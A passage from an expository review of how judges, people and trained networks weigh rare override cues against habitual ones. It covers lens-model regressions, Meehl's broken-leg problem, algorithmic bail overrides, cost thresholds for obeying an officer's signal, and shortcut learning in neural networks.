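An average score can therefore hide the failure, because a system that misses every override gets only one more answer in a thousand wrong. A table of cue weights can hide it too. The signal's weight is zero both for the system that ignores it and for the system that follows it, while the habitual cue's weight is 1 for the first system and 0.998 for the second. Replacing the second system, which never misses an override, with its linear model would introduce the failure, because the model would always follow the habitual cue and miss every override.

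A veto, where the signal always makes +1 the right answer, is slightly easier to detect. The signal then correlates with the truth, but only at about 0.03 because it is so rare. The regression gives the signal a weight of 1 and the habitual cue a weight of 0.999. When the signal is present and the habitual cue is −1, the sum is 0.001, which is nearly a tie, so even the best-fitting weights do not reproduce the rule that the signal alone determines the answer.

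### Objections to linear weights

Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that the method assumes judges apply the same weights in every case, although people may rely on different cues from one case to the next. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026) criticise it for the same reason in *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*. In the reversal example, the habitual cue should have a weight of 1 in ordinary cases and −1 when the signal is present. The regression's 0.998 is the average of the two, weighted by how often each applies.

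Linear models can be defended as tools for predicting judgements, not as descriptions of how people reach them. Goldberg notes that for many kinds of clinical decision, a linear equation predicts a judge's answers about as well as the judge's own reliability allows. That is a good reason to use the models for prediction, but it does not show that judges add up cues. Goldberg also cites an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson (1961), who trained people on 180 combinations of size, shape and colour. The right answers depended on a complicated interaction between the cues. By the end of training, one person's judgements correlated 0.84 with the right answers, and a linear model of those judgements correlated 0.89 with them. A linear model can do well on a task whose rule is not linear, so a high R_e or R_s is weak evidence that the cues do not interact.

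Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues objected that people often do not weigh and add cues. Under their *take-the-best* rule, a person checks cues in order of validity and decides by the first one that favours an option. This lets a single cue settle the answer, as an override should. But Scholten and colleagues cite experiments by Bröder in which most people used the rule only under tight constraints, such as having to pay for information. In his other settings, most people weighed and summed the cues. Take-the-best would also fail in the reversal example. The signal has no validity by itself, so it would come last in the order, after the habitual cue had already decided the answer.

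Scholten and colleagues propose a *diffusion lens model*, in which evidence from the cues builds up over time until it reaches a threshold for one answer. People become more sensitive to cue validity as they gain experience. The model fits both the choices and the response times in earlier experiments, which the lens model equation is not designed to do. But because the model still accumulates evidence, it would need something extra to represent a cue that changes what another cue means.

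The most direct remedy is to add interactions to the regressions. In the reversal example, the researcher can include the product of the habitual cue and the signal as a further predictor. The rule for the truth is then

right answer = habitual cue − 2 × (habitual cue × signal)

This fits every case, so R_e rises to 1. The product has a weight of −2 for the truth and 0 for the system that ignores the signal, so the failure is now visible in the table of weights. But G falls only from 1 to 0.998, because the two sets of predictions differ in one case in a thousand. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that the equation also implicitly penalises errors by their square and equally in both directions. It gives no extra weight to an error that is rare but dangerous, such as driving on when an officer has ordered traffic to stop.

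Weights for interactions are easy to misread because they depend on how the predictors are scaled and coded. If the researcher standardises the predictors (rescales them to the same spread), the −2 shrinks to about −0.06 because the product is nearly always zero. If the signal is instead coded as +1 when absent and −1 when present, the right answer is the habitual cue times the signal, so the product has a weight of 1 and the habitual cue has a weight of zero, although the rule has not changed. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by Einhorn for the general point that the importance of a single cue in a non-additive process may be difficult or impossible to assess.

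The researcher also has to suspect the interaction in advance, because 45 cues form 990 pairs and most datasets are too small to estimate that many products well. The problem is worse when overrides are rare. In the reversal example, a random sample of 1,000 cases contains one override on average, and 37% of such samples contain none.

Other versions of the equation use a different kind of regression. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* uses logistic regression, which suits judgements between two options. Nurses were less accurate with physically simulated patients than with written cases. In the analysis, a lower G accounted for the difference. The result supports Brunswik's demand that studies sample natural situations. But logistic regression still weighs the cues and adds them up, now in log-odds, unless the researcher includes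 their products.

### Language models through the lens

Few studies have applied the lens model to machine-learning systems, though two from 2026 apply it to language models. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses the full lens model equation to analyse how models judged whether 300 short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. The 34 cues, which were text properties such as word length and vocabulary, predicted authorship moderately well, with an R_e of 0.56, or 0.40 on messages held out from the regression.

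Most of the models weighted these cues against their validity after *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On held-out messages, G was −0.49 and −0.58 for two sizes of Gemma 3, −0.61 for Qwen3, and −0.57 for Apertus after its first stage of post-training. For example, the larger Gemma model came to treat long words as a sign of AI, although the human messages contained more of them. Qwen3 already had a G of −0.53 before post-training, so post-training was not always responsible. OLMo 2 had a positive G of +0.37 after its first stage of post-training.

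Laubrock extends the lens model with an internal lens, in which a system first encodes the cues in its internal activity and then turns that activity into an answer. Probes trained on the activity weighted the cues in line with their validity, with G between 0.69 and 0.78. This is expected because the probes learned from the correct labels, but it shows that the activity contained the information. As with the hidden constraint in the car-wash questions, a system can represent a cue and still fail to use it properly.

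The study also found something close to a natural reversal, in which a probe that had learned to recognise AI-written news tended to rank the chat messages the wrong way round. When Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news judgements to OLMo 2's training data, the model judged newspaper and textbook passages better but fell below chance on the chats. Genre acts as the context signal here because it changes what some of the cues mean. A single set of weights for both news and chats would average over the difference.

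In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) compared cue weights without using the full equation. They described 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 45 yes-or-no features, then fitted one additive logistic regression to the court's decisions and one to each of ten language models' decisions. They compared each language model's weights with the court's using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions and −1 when they are opposite. The similarity ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and language models whose weights were closer to the court's also tended to be more accurate.

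On German credit decisions, DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68%, yet their accuracy was similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%, both near chance. This is a strong reason to look beyond accuracy, but additive weights would not reveal a missed override. In the reversal example, the weights for the truth and those for the system that ignores the signal have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. The similarity is still 0.998 if the researcher includes the product and standardises the predictors.

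Researchers can avoid the problem of rarity by choosing the cases themselves. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark of how language models use evidence, varies a source's past reliability, the quality of its current evidence and its independence, and includes all eight combinations in equal numbers. It tests whether a model can identify the source with the better record and, separately, whether swapping the records of two conflicting sources changes the model's choice. This balanced design can also show whether one cue changes the effect of another, provided that researchers compare the individual combinations. If they average over them instead, a cue that reverses another's meaning can again appear to have no effect.

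## When should a rare cue overrule the usual one, and for how long?

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about when a person should depart from a formula that is usually right. In this debate, the formula is the usual cue, and an unusual fact about the case is the rare cue that may overrule it.

### The broken leg and the stop item

The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the problem in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The book compares *statistical prediction*, which combines facts by a fixed rule such as an equation or a table of past rates, with *clinical prediction*, in which an expert combines them mentally. In Meehl's example, retold in Recht's *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), a table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will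 cut the estimate to nearly zero, however well the table has worked so far.

Averaging the two predictions does not help. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a business study that recommended predictions be "50% model and 50% manager". That blend would give Glotz about a 45% chance of reaching the cinema. People still tend to blend predictions. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people combined their own judgement with an algorithm's, but relied on the algorithm too much when their own insight was worth more and too little when it was worth less.

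In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), Meehl returned to the problem. A formula that adds up its cues can still allow a veto if it includes *stop items*, which are facts weighted so heavily that any one of them outweighs all the other factors. If everything else about Glotz's Friday adds up to 5 units of log-odds in favour of the cinema, a broken leg worth −20 brings the total to −15.

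Someone has to think of the stop items in advance, and no list will cover everything that could keep a professor at home, so an expert may notice an exception that nobody listed. Recht explains that Meehl accepted this but wanted researchers to record how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different. If the clinicians are right less often than the table in such cases, the table's prediction should stand.

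### Do experts see too many exceptions?

In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who can override a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than correct ones. Their 1993 chapter describes a baseball experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen. Participants picked the winners of a Most Valuable Player award after being told, correctly, that the player whose team had finished higher won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups did worse than the rule alone. An earlier experiment on psychiatric diagnosis had a similar result, but Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had studied only a few contexts in which people could override a rule.

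The evidence that formulas beat unaided experts is much broader. Grove and colleagues gathered 136 studies that predicted health outcomes or human behaviour both by formula and by clinicians' judgement, and Grove and Meehl (1996) report the results in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The formulas were clearly better in 64 studies, the clinicians were clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. The final version of the analysis, published in 2000, has nearly the same split. The 8 exceptions had no obvious feature in common. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the formula's data and more, so they had a chance to spot rare facts, such as a broken leg, that should overrule the formula.

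However, this meta-analysis could not have detected skill at handling very rare exceptions. Grove and Meehl counted a study as a tie unless the gap was about as large as 60% correct against 50%. If overrides occurred in 1 in 1,000 cases, a clinician who caught every one and matched the formula in ordinary cases would be only 0.1 percentage points more accurate, and the study would count as a tie. The results show that clinicians' departures from formulas do not improve accuracy overall, but a few kinds of departure might.

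Some medical studies suggest that doctors can predict better than a formula. In one from 1989, a critical care doctor who had examined the patients made better predictions than a scoring system called APACHE-II. Dawes and colleagues point out that the doctor may have noticed valid signs that the system left out, and that researchers could add such signs to a formula. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted better than doctors which intensive care patients would survive to leave hospital.

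Bail decisions in a mid-Atlantic US city provide a larger test. Judges there saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant and could override it. They overrode it for 12% of the low-risk defendants it would have released and 54% of the high-risk defendants it would have detained, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). A judge may override the algorithm because they disagree with it about how much risk is acceptable or about who is risky. To isolate disagreement about who is risky, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared each judge with the algorithm at the same overall release rate, counting how many released defendants missed a court date or were arrested again.

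On average, the judges' overrides raised this misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, notes that the sample had only 62 judges, so the successful group is about six people.

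The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates but in different cases, which complicates the claim that experts see too many exceptions. The better judges seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and in a survey they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The worse judges gave too much weight to weak predictors such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Such an event is vivid and rare, like a broken leg, but it gives almost no information about the next defendant.

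When exceptions are written down, language models may be more likely to miss one that applies than to invoke one that doesn't. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), a benchmark that includes documented exceptions to professional rules, models wrongly kept to the default rule in 3.5% of the relevant responses and wrongly invoked an exception in 1.3%.

### Simple rules that let one cue decide

Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues (2008), in *From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)*, suggest that the clinicians' poor record may come from failing to use simple rules. Clinicians rarely learn how their predictions turned out, so they have little chance to discover which cues are best. They also have to justify their decisions, which encourages them to consider everything.

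The best-known of these rules is take-the-best. In an example by Katsikopoulos and colleagues, a person has to say whether Nuremberg or Leipzig has more inhabitants. The most valid cue is whether a city has a university, but both cities have one. The person therefore uses the next cue, whether a city has a football team, and chooses Nuremberg because only Nuremberg has one.

Validity here means how often a cue is right in the comparisons where it favours one option, so a cue can rank first even if it seldom applies. Take-the-best can therefore give a rare veto the priority it needs, although it fails on reversals. The ranking is hard to learn, because a cue that has been right three times out of three may be a reliable veto or may have been right by chance.

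Take-the-best is closely linked to stop items. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) treats the rule as equivalent to a weighted sum in which each weight is twice the next. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the top cue outweighs the other three, which total 7. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a proof that when each weight in a regression exceeds the sum of those below it, the regression cannot be more accurate than take-the-best. The two can still give different answers if an engineer adds another cue to the sum, because the lower cues may then outweigh the top one, while take-the-best stops before reaching them.

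Simple rules also do well in practice. Take-the-best has beaten regression, nearest-neighbour methods and decision trees on many data sets, according to *Simple trees in complex forests* (2016). But *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) found that logistic regression did better on one data set, about cars' fuel mileage. Take-the-best became considerably more accurate on that data set once it could learn how large a difference in a cue had to be to count.

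The equivalent for sorting cases into two classes is a *fast-and-frugal tree*, a short series of questions, each of which can settle the case. Fischer and colleagues (2002) designed one for deciding whether a child with pneumonia needs macrolides, a class of antibiotics. The doctor first asks whether the fever has lasted more than two days. If not, the child gets no macrolides. If so, the doctor prescribes them only if the child is over three. The tree identified 72% of the children at high risk of the relevant infection, compared with 75% for a logistic regression, and the first question settled almost 40% of cases.

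A decision tree for the junction would first check whether an officer is directing traffic, and would use the light only if not. This is the simplest form of gating. But the successes of simple rules are also measured by average scores, mostly on problems without rare overrides. A car's detector will sometimes report an officer who is not there, and the tree would then ignore the light because it treats the result of its first check as correct.

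### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that an override is in force, given everything the system has observed. Following the habitual cue is a mistake only if there is an override, so its expected cost is p × M, where M is the cost of a missed override. Obeying the override cue is a mistake only if there is none, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a false override. The system should obey when

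p × M > (1 − p) × F

or, rearranged, when p is greater than F / (F + M). If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. The formula assumes that the cues conflict and that the system can read the command. Recht gives the general principle, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald: for cases that look the same, the best decision depends only on how often each outcome occurs and how the errors are scored.

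Suppose that overrides are in force in 1 case in 1,000, and that a detector responds to 95% of them but also gives a false alarm in 1% of ordinary cases. In 100,000 cases, it detects 95 of the 100 overrides and gives 999 false alarms in the 99,900 ordinary cases. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are correct, so p is 8.7%. Obeying an alarm is better than ignoring it only if missing an override does more than 999 / 95, or about 10.5, times as much harm as obeying a false alarm.

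| Overrides in force | Overrides detected | False alarms | Probability that an alarm is correct | Obey if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 8.7% | 10.5 times a false override |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 9.1% | 10.0 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 90.5% | 0.11 times |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 1% | 91.3% | 0.09 times |

Detecting every override barely raises the probability that an alarm is real, but cutting false alarms to 0.01% raises it to about 90%. The probability is also higher where overrides are common, such as at a junction where the system already knows that police are managing an accident. Requiring a second alarm can also help. If the two alarms' errors are independent, the false alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the car detects only 90% of overrides instead of 95%. The gain disappears if the same thing causes both false alarms, such as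 a construction worker's jacket that resembles a police uniform.

The harm a mistake can cause depends on what the override commands. If an officer orders drivers to stop at a green light, missing the signal may cause a collision, while detecting one that isn't there causes a needless stop, so a car should obey on fairly weak evidence. It needs much stronger evidence that an officer is waving drivers through a red light, because missing that signal usually causes some delay and acting on a false one may be fatal. A single confidence threshold for all gestures would be wrong for at least one of these commands. Slowing down to look again is often better than making either error.

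Kitazaki and Myhre studied how human drivers respond when a gesture conflicts with a rule in *Effects of Non-Verbal Communication Cues on Decisions and Confidence of Drivers*. They interviewed 65 people in Iowa City, showed them animations of two cars approaching a junction without lights or signs, and demonstrated the other driver's hand gestures in person. Participants rated how often they would give way, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). For 33 of them, one car was turning left and the other was going straight, which gave it priority. Nearly all of them knew this rule.

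When the participant had priority but the other driver sped up and held out a palm to mean "stop", the mean rating was 4.12, significantly higher than when the other car kept a constant speed and its driver made no gesture. Speeding up without the gesture made no significant difference. When the other driver sped up and gestured but also had priority, the mean was 4.94. If the gesture had switched the priority rule off, the two means should have been equal. The gap suggests that participants as a group weighed the gesture against the rule, although the same averages could arise if some always obeyed the gesture and others ignored it.

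Participants also gave way less often when a driver who had priority slowed down and waved them on, but they became less confident about what that driver intended. This caution makes sense because going by mistake is more dangerous than waiting by mistake. Weighing the wave against the right-of-way rule may also be reasonable, since another motorist lacks a police officer's authority. Kitazaki and Myhre note that real drivers have to decide quickly and spot the gesture from a distance, which their interviews did not require.

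### Forged overrides

The calculation so far assumes that false alarms are accidental, but someone may forge an override cue. Suppose that 100,000 cases include 100 real overrides and 100 forged ones, and that the better detector accepts 95% of each. Suppose also that it still raises accidental false alarms in 0.01% of cases. It then raises 95 correct alarms, 95 caused by forgeries and about 10 accidental ones, so the probability that an alarm is correct drops from about 90% to 48%.

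Better gesture recognition cannot raise the probability that a command is real above 50%, because the forger makes the same gesture as the officer. The system needs evidence that is harder to copy, such as confirmation from the police control room. If that check stopped 99% of forgeries and let through 95% of real commands, the probability would return to about 90%.

A forger can also choose the moment when a false override would do the most harm, which raises F and with it the threshold. Past rates of forgery are a poor guide to future rates, because people will forge a signal more often once they learn that it works.

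### How long an override lasts

A *two-state model* adds the passage of time, which the causal-inference models of perception leave out. At any moment an override is either in force or not, and it has a fixed chance of starting or ending in each second. If p is the probability that it is in force now, g is the chance of starting and h is the chance of ending, then one second later, without new evidence, the probability is

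p × (1 − h) + (1 − p) × g

Suppose h is 1%, so an override lasts 100 seconds on average. For overrides to be in force 1/1,000 of the time, g must be about 0.00001, or one override every 28 hours of driving. Over a few seconds, g is small enough to ignore.

If a bus then hides the officer for five seconds, and the driver was certain of the override beforehand, the probability that it is still in force is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. A system without memory can use only the background rate of 1 in 1,000, so it immediately starts obeying the traffic light again. Driverless cars have made a similar error by moving off too early at stopped school buses.

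How long the system should follow the override depends on how bad each kind of error is. If both are equally bad, the system should follow the override until its probability falls below 50%, which takes 69 seconds. If a false override is ten times worse than a missed one, the threshold is 91% and the system should follow the override for only nine seconds.

When a detector has a clear view of the road and would detect an officer 95% of the time, a report that nobody is there is strong evidence that the override has ended. If the system starts out certain that the override is in force and the detector's errors are independent, one such report after a second lowers the probability that it is still in force to 0.83, and another a second later lowers it to 0.19. The system therefore has to distinguish a clear view with no officer from a blocked view.

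These figures depend heavily on h. If overrides had a 10% chance of ending each second, the probability that one was still in force after five seconds with the cue hidden would be 0.59 instead of 0.95. Roadworks can last for months and an officer's intervention for minutes, so one value of h will not suit every kind of override. The model also assumes that an override is equally likely to end however long it has lasted, which is unrealistic for overrides that tend to last a typical length of time.

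Even if the officer is still in charge, the command may have changed from "go" to "stop" while the bus blocked the driver's view. If each second there is a 5% chance that the officer changes the command and a 1% chance that the officer stops being in charge, the probability that neither has happened after five seconds is 0.95⁵ × 0.99⁵, or about 0.74. The driver should still distrust the light, but has good reason to wait until the officer is visible before entering the junction.

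## Why does training favour the habitual cue?

Suppose engineers train a driving system on junctions where following the traffic light is correct in 999 cases out of 1,000 and an officer overrules the light in the other. Training adjusts the system's weights to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how badly its predictions fit the training data. Following the light removes nearly all of the loss, so learning about the officer can reduce it only slightly further.

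### The arithmetic of the loss

The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. For each case it equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the system gave to the right answer, and its unit is the nat. A system that knows nothing gives "stop" and "go" 50% each, so its loss is ln 2, or 0.693. A system that uses only the light does best by giving the light's answer a probability of 99.9%, which is ln 999, or about 6.9, in log-odds. Its average loss is then

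0.999 × (−ln 0.999) + 0.001 × (−ln 0.001) ≈ 0.0010 + 0.0069 = 0.0079

The light alone removes 98.9% of the original loss, and learning the override perfectly could remove only the other 1.1%.

Most training uses gradient descent, which changes each weight in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With cross-entropy loss, each case pushes on the log-odds in proportion to the probability the system gives to the wrong answer. At the start, this push is 0.5 for every case. Once the system gives the light's answer a probability of 99.9%, the push is only 0.001 for an ordinary case and 0.999 for an override case. But override cases come up once in 1,000, so the average push on the officer's weight is about 0.001, compared with about 0.5 on the light's weight at the start.

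The effect on training time is large. Suppose a system has one weight for the light and one for the officer's command. Both start at zero, and each step changes each weight by the average push on it. The light's answer reaches a probability of 99% after about 110 steps. The system starts to obey the officer only after about 8,600 steps, when the officer's weight overtakes the light's.

If the system only weighs the officer's signal against the light's, the officer's weight must exceed the light's 6.9 units, and this threshold rises during training. As the officer's weight begins to account for the exceptions, the light is always right in the remaining cases, so training raises the light's weight further. When the officer's weight overtakes it, the light's weight is about 7.3 and still growing.

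### Which overrides can a sum represent?

Suppose a green light counts as +1, a red light counts as −1, and positive log-odds mean "go". With a weight of 6.9, the light contributes +6.9 or −6.9. The officer's raised arm can act as a veto, like Meehl's broken leg. If it contributes −14, the car stops even at a green light.

A replacement works the same way if the officer's command counts as +1 for "go" and −1 for "stop", with a weight of 14. Waving cars through a red light gives 14 − 6.9 = 7.1, and stopping them at a green light gives −7.1. In both cases, enough other evidence agreeing with the light could still outweigh the officer's command.

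A weighted sum of the cues cannot represent a reversal, whatever the weights. Let v be the habitual cue's weight, w the weight of the signal that reverses it, and b a constant. Without the signal, the answer must follow the habitual cue, so b + v must be positive and b − v negative, which requires v to be positive. With the signal, the answer must be the opposite, so b + v + w must be negative and b − v + w positive, which requires v to be negative.

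A neural network with hidden layers can represent a reversal, because it can compute what amounts to the product of the two cues. But it may learn this product late. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, typically learn low-order interactions before higher-order ones. The habitual cue is useful without any interaction, so the network may learn to use it first.

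### Simple cues come first

Machine-learning researchers call this broad pattern *shortcut learning*. A network trained only to reduce its average error will adopt any cue that helps. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a study of shortcuts in large vision models, adds that networks prefer simple cues even when more complex but more informative ones are present.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made this preference measurable by defining a cue's simplicity as the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes using that cue alone. In one of their artificial data sets, the simplest of 50 cues needed only one straight piece but could be right at most 95% of the time. The other 49 needed more complicated boundaries and were always right. The networks relied entirely on the simplest cue, even though the training data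 contained cues that would have made them more accurate.

In another data set, Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. When they shuffled the digits among the images, the network's scores no longer separated the classes at all, but shuffling the photographs made essentially no difference.

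In these data, the networks ignored the complex cues even though every example contained them. Almost no examples contain an override cue, and using one requires a more complex rule than using the light. However, a preference for simple rules often helps networks handle new data.

### The fading training signal

A second proposed cause is *gradient starvation*. Once a network handles an example correctly using one cue, that example no longer pushes it to learn another. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which found that when one cue is more frequent than another within a class, the frequent cue slows the learning of the rare one.

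In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined one cue as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified network with two cues of unequal strength whose learning is coupled. They also trained a small network to separate two curved groups of points. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When the researchers moved the groups just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not change this.

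Starvation mainly affects examples in which the officer agrees with the light. If the system predicts what the light indicates with 99.9% confidence, the push is 0.001 when an officer waves cars through a green light and 0.999 when the officer waves them through a red one. One conflict therefore contributes about as much as 1,000 agreements, so a system may learn very little from a training set full of officers if they mostly confirm the lights. But starvation cannot explain why a system would miss overrides after training on many conflicts, because the habitual cue leaves the error large in those examples.

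The bias towards the habitual cue has more than one source. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed linear networks trained on data in which most examples share one cue. The networks learned the majority's cue faster, and it still had more influence at the end of training. Penalising overconfident outputs, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed as a remedy, did not remove the imbalance.

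For squared-error loss, Lim and colleagues derive how much weight each group's cue ends up with. If the groups' average inputs are perpendicular and of length 1, the weight has size

π / (σ² + π)

where π is the group's share of the training data and σ² is the variance within groups. Suppose one group has 99.9% of the cases and the other 0.1%. With a variance of 0.1, their weights are 0.91 and 0.01. With a variance of 0.0001, they are 1.00 and 0.91. In this model, a rare cue can gain nearly full influence if it always looks almost the same. Police officers vary in uniform, build, posture and distance, so they are closer to the first case. The model does not include conflicts between the cues, though, and real networks are not linear.

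Training conditions also affect which cue a network favours. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a network to sort handwritten digits into low and high, with the digits' colour as a shortcut. The network learned the colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit itself only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut, while using fewer examples per training step weakened it. Their theory gives a similar result about step-by-step randomness, but it assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two cues, whereas a system learning to obey officers would first have to develop the part that detects them.

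### Predictive cues and available cues

A cue's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the correct output in the training data. Its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The two often go together, so in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built data sets in which they could change one without changing the other.

Each example had a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut cue that was right between 50% and 90% of the time. The researchers mixed both into a list of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution. They trained networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on a grid of 900 cue combinations. They measured how much more each network relied on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier would. This *shortcut bias* runs from −1 to 1, and zero means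 the optimal balance.

When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but had 64 times the core cue's amplification, they still relied on it too much. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear networks were nearly unbiased, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a condition for which cue has more influence in a simplified two-layer network. The condition depends on each cue's amplification multiplied by the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations. For cues that are right 90% and 85% of the time, these distances are 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive cue has more influence once its amplification is about 24% greater than the other cue's. The derivation relies on several approximations, so this is a rough guide.

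The same thing happened with images. When the researchers trained ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, on drawings of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, it over-relied on the larger shape even when that shape's colour was less predictive. In photographs of birds, the network relied on the background more than was justified by how well the background predicted the class. Its accuracy on birds against misleading backgrounds improved when the researchers removed parts of the background or its colour.

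Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks are nearly unbiased need not contradict Lim and colleagues' results, because the two studies looked at different causes of bias. Hermann and colleagues changed how easy a cue was to extract, and their theory assumes very little variation within each class. Lim and colleagues changed how many examples had the cue, and found that the bias arises from variation within classes.

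Both causes favour the traffic light, which is present in almost every example and is bright and standardised. Unlike the shortcuts in these experiments, it is also the more predictive cue overall, so relying on it heavily is not a statistical mistake.

### Changing how reliable the habitual cue is

If training favours a cue because it is reliable, making it less reliable during training should weaken the preference. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. Each image showed an object and a texture. The object always determined the right label, and the texture matched it with a probability p that the researchers set. With ten classes, p = 0.1 means the texture carries no information about the label, and p = 1 means it predicts the label perfectly.

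The researchers mainly measured accuracy on conflict images, where the texture pointed to the wrong class. They also recorded how often the network chose the texture's class on these images.

The first experiment used four shapes and four textures. A small convolutional network trained on highly predictive textures was right on 89.4% of images like those in training, but on only 5.6% of images where shape and texture conflicted. When training began with random textures, it was right on 87.7% and 81.2% respectively. A small transformer also learned to rely on texture, scoring 100% on matching images and 3.8% on conflicting ones. Starting its training with images that emphasised structure, such as outlines and silhouettes, raised its accuracy on conflicting images to 64.3%.

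In the second experiment, networks first learned handwritten digits at various values of p, then trained for one pass through data in which texture was a strong cue. A small convolutional network's conflict accuracy was 63.3% after starting at p = 0.25, 12.5% after p = 0.75 and 3.2% after p = 1. A small attention-based network's accuracy fell from 95.4% after p = 0.25 to 48.0% after p = 1.

The third experiment kept ten image representations fixed, including several from large pretrained networks, and trained only a simple classifier on top of each. On textured digits, average conflict accuracy fell from 58.9% at p = 0.1 to 38.3% at p = 0.75 and 0.5% at p = 1. A more reliable texture therefore led to more errors on conflicts even though the representations did not change. The classifiers did best on conflicts when the representation made the digit's shape easy to read.

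In the fourth experiment, the researchers laid textures over photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They again trained simple classifiers on fixed representations, and also trained whole networks from scratch. They then trained these networks further on images where the texture was highly predictive. The table gives the averages.

| Texture matches the label in training | Fixed representation: matching images | Fixed representation: conflicts | Whole network: conflicts | Whole network: conflicts after one more pass with predictive textures |
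|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 30.5% | 4.7% |
| 25% | 72.0% | 55.2% | 24.3% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 15.4% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 11.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 100%, degraded images | 83.6% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy on matching images rises down the first five rows while accuracy on conflicting images falls, so an ordinary test would favour the classifiers that do worst on conflicting ones. Degrading the images did not help, because the texture still predicted the label.

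Weaker training on the task does not explain the difference. With one pretrained transformer, classifiers trained at p = 0.5 and those trained on degraded images at p = 1 had almost the same accuracy on matching images (89.4% and 89.1%), but their accuracies on conflicting images were 72.5% and 3.7%. The conditions also ranked in the same order at four strengths of the texture overlay, and a separate check with grey or randomly coloured textures showed the same pattern.

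The benefit of unreliable textures disappeared quickly. A single pass through images with predictive textures cut the best whole network's conflict accuracy from 30.5% to 4.7%, and after 48 passes every network chose the texture's class every time. This undercuts the title's emphasis on early training, because a cue's reliability late in training mattered at least as much. Park and colleagues conclude that engineers must keep the shortcut unreliable throughout training. For a driving system, this suggests that a final round of training on ordinary traffic could undo earlier practice with officers.

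The study has two important gaps as evidence about overrides. First, it tested no reliability between 75% and 100%, the range where a traffic light belongs. For fixed representations, conflict accuracy drops from 44.9% to 11.4% across that range, but the results don't show where in the range the drop occurs. Second, the object always indicated the right answer, so a network could do the whole task while ignoring texture. A driver can't ignore the light and has to learn when it applies. The textures were also artificial, and the researchers caution that the tests on fixed representations don't show how those representations developed.

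### Animals can learn more than a sum

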